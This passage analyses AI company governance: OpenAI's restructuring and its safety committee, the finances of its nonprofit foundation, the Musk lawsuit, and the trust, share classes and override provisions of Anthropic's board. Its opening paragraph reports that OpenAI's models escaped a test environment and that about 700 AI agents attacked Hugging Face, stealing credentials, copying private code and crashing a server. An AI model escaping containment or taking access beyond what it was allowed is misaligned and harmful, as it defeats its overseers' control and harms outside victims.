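A serious incident that summer tested how far the committee's authority extended. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and copied private code. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

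The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it extended to these decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the business. A committee in that position can review a finished model before release more easily than it can follow daily decisions about testing. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

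### What the attorneys general can enforce

The conditions also require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its mission every year and its senior managers to be available to meet Bonta's office each quarter. Directors who sit on both the company's board and the Foundation's must attend annual training on their separate duties. The company must provide the Foundation with staff, research and access to its models without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

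California can take disputes over the agreement to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The agreement gives the attorney general advance notice of a sale of the company or a change to its mission, but no express veto over either. OpenAI must also publish its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise does not appear in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

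Jennings said the agreement would put safety first and that both offices would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. But it said the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, because the mission no longer ranks above investors' interests in decisions outside safety, such as lobbying.

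### What the charity gained and lost

Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit came last in the order of payments. Let K be the total of everyone else's capped claims, and D everything the company ever pays out. Once D exceeded K, the nonprofit received D − K. A holder of 26% of the shares receives 0.26D. The two are equal when

**D − K = 0.26D, so D = K / 0.74**

With an invented K of $300 billion, the old terms pay the charity more once total payouts pass about $405 billion.

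| Total payouts | Charity under the old terms | Charity with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $780 billion |

The charity gave up a claim that would pay out only if OpenAI was extremely successful, and received shares that pay out in any success. Which is worth more depends on how likely extreme success is and how large the payouts would be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that payouts total $200 billion and a 20% chance that they total $2 trillion. The shares pay more in the likelier case, but the old terms are worth $340 billion on average and the shares only about $146 billion. If the larger total were $600 billion instead, the old terms would be worth $60 billion on average and the shares about $73 billion.

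The formula leaves out several things that favour the new terms. K was set to grow, because Microsoft's largest cap was due to rise every year and each new round of investment would have added claims. If K doubled to $600 billion, the old terms would pay the Foundation more only when D exceeded about $811 billion. The Foundation can also sell shares now, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing for decades. Finally, D depends on the structure, because if investors had refused to put hundreds of billions into a company with capped returns, OpenAI might never have earned the profits that would have made the old claim valuable.

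However, the Foundation's 26% stake will shrink if OpenAI issues new shares. The formula omits the value of the control the Foundation gave up and a small equity stake, reportedly about 2%, that the nonprofit held under the old structure.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. The warrant restores part of what the Foundation lost in the most profitable outcomes. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation's old claim on profits had the same fault, because it paid nothing until profits became enormous.

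Critics think the nonprofit received too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he wrote that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers advised the board, which approved the terms unanimously, and that the shares and warrant could make the nonprofit the largest single beneficiary of OpenAI's success. Jennings hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis. Bonta decided not to object partly because OpenAI assured him that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit received a fair price, because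 OpenAI has not disclosed the caps it replaced or the full terms of the warrant.

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, a tiny fraction of its wealth, but it had begun the year with only $14 million and had held the new shares for just two months. The Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society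 resilient to AI, but gave no timetable.

These grants may do a lot of good, but they don't restrain the business. They also depend on the business's value, so the more the Foundation plans to give away, the more it has to lose from a costly safety decision.

### Whether the controls respond to the right dangers

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, the legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that the new structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a social purpose. OpenAI already had a mission and used the form to make profit a legitimate aim.

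Goldblatt identifies three resulting problems. PBC law, which protects directors who give up some profit for a public benefit, protects OpenAI's directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. Delaware also lets companies shield directors from damages for careless decisions, which are among the decisions a mission-controlled company most needs to police. And a mission as broad as benefiting humanity gives courts no standard for judging whether directors balanced it properly against profit.

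The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues partly addresses this, because they have nothing to weigh the mission against. But it works only if someone recognises a decision as a safety issue. Goldblatt worries more about commercial pressure that builds up without reaching a formal checkpoint, as in the decisions to keep testing before the Hugging Face attack. Goldblatt also thinks private governance cannot withstand government compulsion or a chief executive who acts alone. In the example given, a confrontation with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, Anthropic resisted the government's demands and OpenAI did not visibly do so. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. One dispute involving two companies is too little evidence to establish that, but it does show that OpenAI's more elaborate controls did not ensure resistance.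 Goldblatt thinks such controls are useful mainly because they make failures visible to regulators.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, has taken its objections to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, two of its members, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), warn that investors may not realise that a charity controls OpenAI, that the charity could sell its stake and keep control, and that the company's articles do not define the safety decisions reserved to the charity. They want the SEC to pause a listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses these risks.

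Weissman says the nonprofit's control has too little effect, while the coalition warns shareholders that the effect could be large. Both can be right, because the Foundation has extensive legal powers but has rarely been seen to use them. Investors who buy shares assuming the Foundation will never use these powers are likely to fight it if it does.

### The lawsuit, the inquiry and the listing

No court has decided whether the restructuring was lawful. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury ruled only on a three-year limit for bringing the claims, not on whether OpenAI had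 violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). It therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

The verdict leaves the attorneys general as the public's main legal representatives. In response to a public records request, Bonta's office confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it was investigating OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy described the investigation as ongoing in July 2026. The confirmation does not establish that OpenAI broke its agreement.

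OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By September, press reports pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares to the public would require the 21 days' notice to California only if it changed the company's mission, the Class N rights or who controls the company. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will remain in place after a listing.

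## Anthropic's benefit corporation and the trust that elects its board

Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit above it and no cap on investors' returns. Its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of outsiders that elects most of the directors. Investors accepted an early version of the Trust in 2021, so Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, never had to take a claim on profits away from a charity to raise money.

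### A stockholder with no interest in profit

In 2023 Anthropic explained the design by arguing that the public bears costs but has no contract to protect it, which is close to the extended version of Hansmann's theory. PBC status lets directors weigh those costs, but they still answer only to stockholders, who have money at stake. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

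The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware common law. Trustees usually hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust they serve an aim instead, which here is the same as the company's. The Trust holds Class T stock, which pays nothing but elects directors. Under the original schedule, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that article. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought a young company works best when few people have a say. It also gave its newer investors a board seat.

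Class T stock entitles the trustees to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The right to notice does not include a veto, so trustees who object must persuade the directors or replace the ones they elected. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and to intervene in rare decisions with consequences far outside the company, such as whether to evaluate a future model for catastrophic risks instead of hurrying it to market.

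Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah ran global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures US, which supports charitable projects. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

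Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to the critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January.

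### The slow path to a majority

Anthropic had promised the Trust a majority of the board within four years. The Trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, about three years after Anthropic issued the Class T stock. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, had joined the board about two years earlier, followed by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

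The majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty when loops described the board on 7 October. For more than four months the Trust had three of the six directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

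Apart from choosing directors, the trustees mainly advise. Anthropic has consulted them on changes to its safety policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The Trust also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish this report every year, more often than Delaware law requires. The trustees therefore know more than OpenAI's directors did when ChatGPT came out, but much of their information comes from the company.

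### Who holds what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors bought $93.5 billion of stock in the public offering, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and, for the number of directors and some of the holders, on *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

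| Class | Votes | Claim on profit | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company that the seven co-founders own, the Founder LLC |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
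| T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | The Trust |

In Hansmann's theory, a firm's owners have both a vote and a claim on its profit. Only Anthropic's Class A stock combines a general vote with a claim on profit, and its holders cannot outvote the founders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, warns that these shareholders may have little practical influence.

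The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but according to Zinner, one of those four requires additional approval. If someone outside the Trust can withhold that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, which is not a majority.

### The founders' share

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three without anyone else's support. Their ordinary shares alone would have given them much less influence after the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much stock Anthropic issues. In its prospectus, quoted by Reuters, Anthropic justified the share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

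The Class F share pays nothing, and the founders who vote it can resist other shareholders. But unlike the trustees, they have a large personal interest in the share price. At the $965 billion valuation that investors put on Anthropic in May 2026, even a 1% stake was worth almost $10 billion.

The founders' majority also depends on their voting together. If the seven founders divided the 50.1% equally, each would have about 7.2%. One founder who sided with a united Class A would defeat the other six by 57.1% to 42.9%. The founders' rules for settling disagreements therefore matter as much as the size of their vote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed the founders' agreement with its prospectus in October. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, which gives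 him some votes outside the founders' company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. In an ordinary company with special founder shares, control might then pass to public shareholders or the founders' heirs.

### Suppliers without votes

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares that the underwriters sold. Together they have a claim to 28% of the profit, but their Class N stock does not let them vote for directors. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes Class A stock and gains a vote. The converted stock would still share in only 49.9% of the vote, so these sales could not create a majority against the founders.

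Their contracts give them another kind of influence. Rijo reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the public version. Google's purchase in November used up part of its commitment, and according to Zinner, $10 billion of conditional financing remained. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as it delivered and deployed its chips, and has already bought half. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for computing equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

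A supplier could use such terms for hold-up, since Anthropic has already planned its business around the supplier's equipment. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. In the short run, its cash gives it a good deal of protection. About $70.7 billion of those commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, which then added about $117 billion, bringing the total to more than three times the year's commitments. Anthropic could lose Google's remaining $10 billion and carry on, but it will need growing revenue or new investors to pay for the later years.

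Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft's role at OpenAI in 2023 is a reason to take the possibility seriously, because Microsoft had no right to choose directors there either.

### Who could stop a delay

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when safety and commercial pressure conflict. Suppose Anthropic has a profitable new model ready and the board votes to hold it back for six months. The Trust's four directors vote for the delay, and the three the founders elected vote against it.

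Public shareholders could sell their stock or complain. A large enough holder could sue, but PBC directors have wide discretion. Class A holders could not replace any director, even if all of them wanted the model released. Amazon and Google could not vote. If the delay made Anthropic miss revenue targets, Google might withhold money, but Anthropic would have enough cash to wait six months.

The founders would do better to persuade one of the other four directors than to replace their own three, which would change nothing. As the company's managers, they would control much of the information those four relied on. An empty seat would also help the founders, because with only three Trust directors in office the vote would be three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei could then have broken the tie in favour of release, and the trustees' delay in replacing Kreps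 would have let the founders win.

The trustees could reverse the delay on their own by removing their directors and electing others. They have no financial reason to do so, but they might think the directors had misjudged the danger. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The powers Anthropic described in 2023 are less direct and consist of receiving notice and choosing directors. To stop the board from releasing a model they considered dangerous, the trustees might have to replace several directors before the launch.

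The result is different if the founders support the delay, because they and the Trust choose the whole board between them and outside investors have no vote that could force a release. The structure's main strength is that a campaign like the one against Danone's chief executive would fail at Anthropic unless it won over the founders or the trustees.

### The override

If the founders oppose the delay, they could also try to overrule the Trust. In 2023, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because design mistakes would become rarer and the stakes higher. Analyses before the listing reported thresholds of up to 85%. At that level, holders of just over 15% of the votes could protect the Trust by withholding their votes.

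Critics could not judge how strong this protection was because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders' power to override the Trust might leave the trustees with little real authority. loops found no such power in the company's charter, which allowed Class T stock to be converted only with the Trust's consent, and concluded that it must be in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic later filed the agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to Rijo.

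Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. They would probably do so through Class E stock, since it gives employees only votes on a few matters. Employees who join a competitor lose this stock, so a rival could not gain influence over the Trust by hiring Anthropic's staff.

Giving the override to founders and employees changes its purpose. When a large majority of stockholders held it, it protected investors against trustees who might destroy the company, and Fried and Reiter welcomed it for that reason. Founders and employees know the technology better than most investors, and many joined because of the mission. But they are also the people the Trust most needs to restrain if they become too eager to release a product. OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated its board in 2023 without any formal power over it, whereas the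 same coalition at Anthropic has a legal way to override the Trust.

Trustees who know this have reason to avoid a confrontation they expect to lose. In the example, the delay would probably survive if the staff were divided or thought the danger was real, but it would be much less secure if they agreed with the founders that the trustees were wrong. The Trust still has some protection, because the founders would have to persuade employees who understand the model and could expose a weak argument.

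### The case against the Trust and the case for it

For three years, critics could fairly complain that the Trust was secret. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* objected that Anthropic boasted about the Trust without giving outsiders the means to assess it. That complaint is weaker now that the public can read the agreement, but the public still has little power to enforce it. According to the lawyers who described the design in 2023, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake may enforce the Trust. The post's author had worried that this was a loophole, until someone else explained that it was a normal feature of Delaware law that applied only if the trustees broke the rules. Even so, the people the Trust exists to protect are not among those who may enforce it. Anthropic has never been a charity, so state attorneys general do not have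 the authority over it that they have over OpenAI.

The trustees' power to choose their successors is harder to assess. Zinner reports that they appoint new members by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and that they can serve any number of one-year terms. This prevents investors from packing the Trust, but trustees with similar views could also keep choosing people like themselves, and outsiders would have no ordinary way to correct them. OpenAI's board in 2023 also chose its own members, and its independence from investors did not prevent it from misjudging how much support it had.

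Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The appointments give this view some support. Christiano was the only founding trustee whose organisation did technical work on AI alignment, and he left within a year. A judge and a central banker, chosen later, brought experience of running public institutions, and the directors come mostly from business. People with these backgrounds may be good at recognising when managers are evading a question, but they are less likely to spot a technical danger that the managers have missed. Weiss expects this weakness in outsiders.

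*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that control by the founders could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it concentrates decisions about safety and acceptable use in a small group. On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus commits Anthropic to accept outside evaluators inside the company, but otherwise to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it faces strong competitive pressure and will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. Founders who believe this may oppose a costly delay even without pressure from shareholders.

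In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, host Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Special voting shares can keep control with people who hold that commitment today, but cannot stop them from changing their minds.

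The Trust's defenders can answer that it exists partly for that possibility. The trustees own no stake that a delay would reduce, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's billions of dollars for charity depend on OpenAI's success. The trustees can fill a majority of the board without investors' approval, and the founders need the staff's help to overrule them. The override also protects Anthropic if the trustees act as rashly as Fried and Reiter think the guardians of Ben & Jerry's did.

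The case for the Trust may become stronger as the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the arrangements as a plan for long after Anthropic's leaders have left. While the founders remain, the trustees are a check on people who already claim to share their aims. Afterwards, the trustees may be the main obstacle between the company's managers and its shareholders, and they will have had years to learn how the company works. How useful they are will then depend on whom they have chosen as successors and whether they have kept their seats on the board filled.
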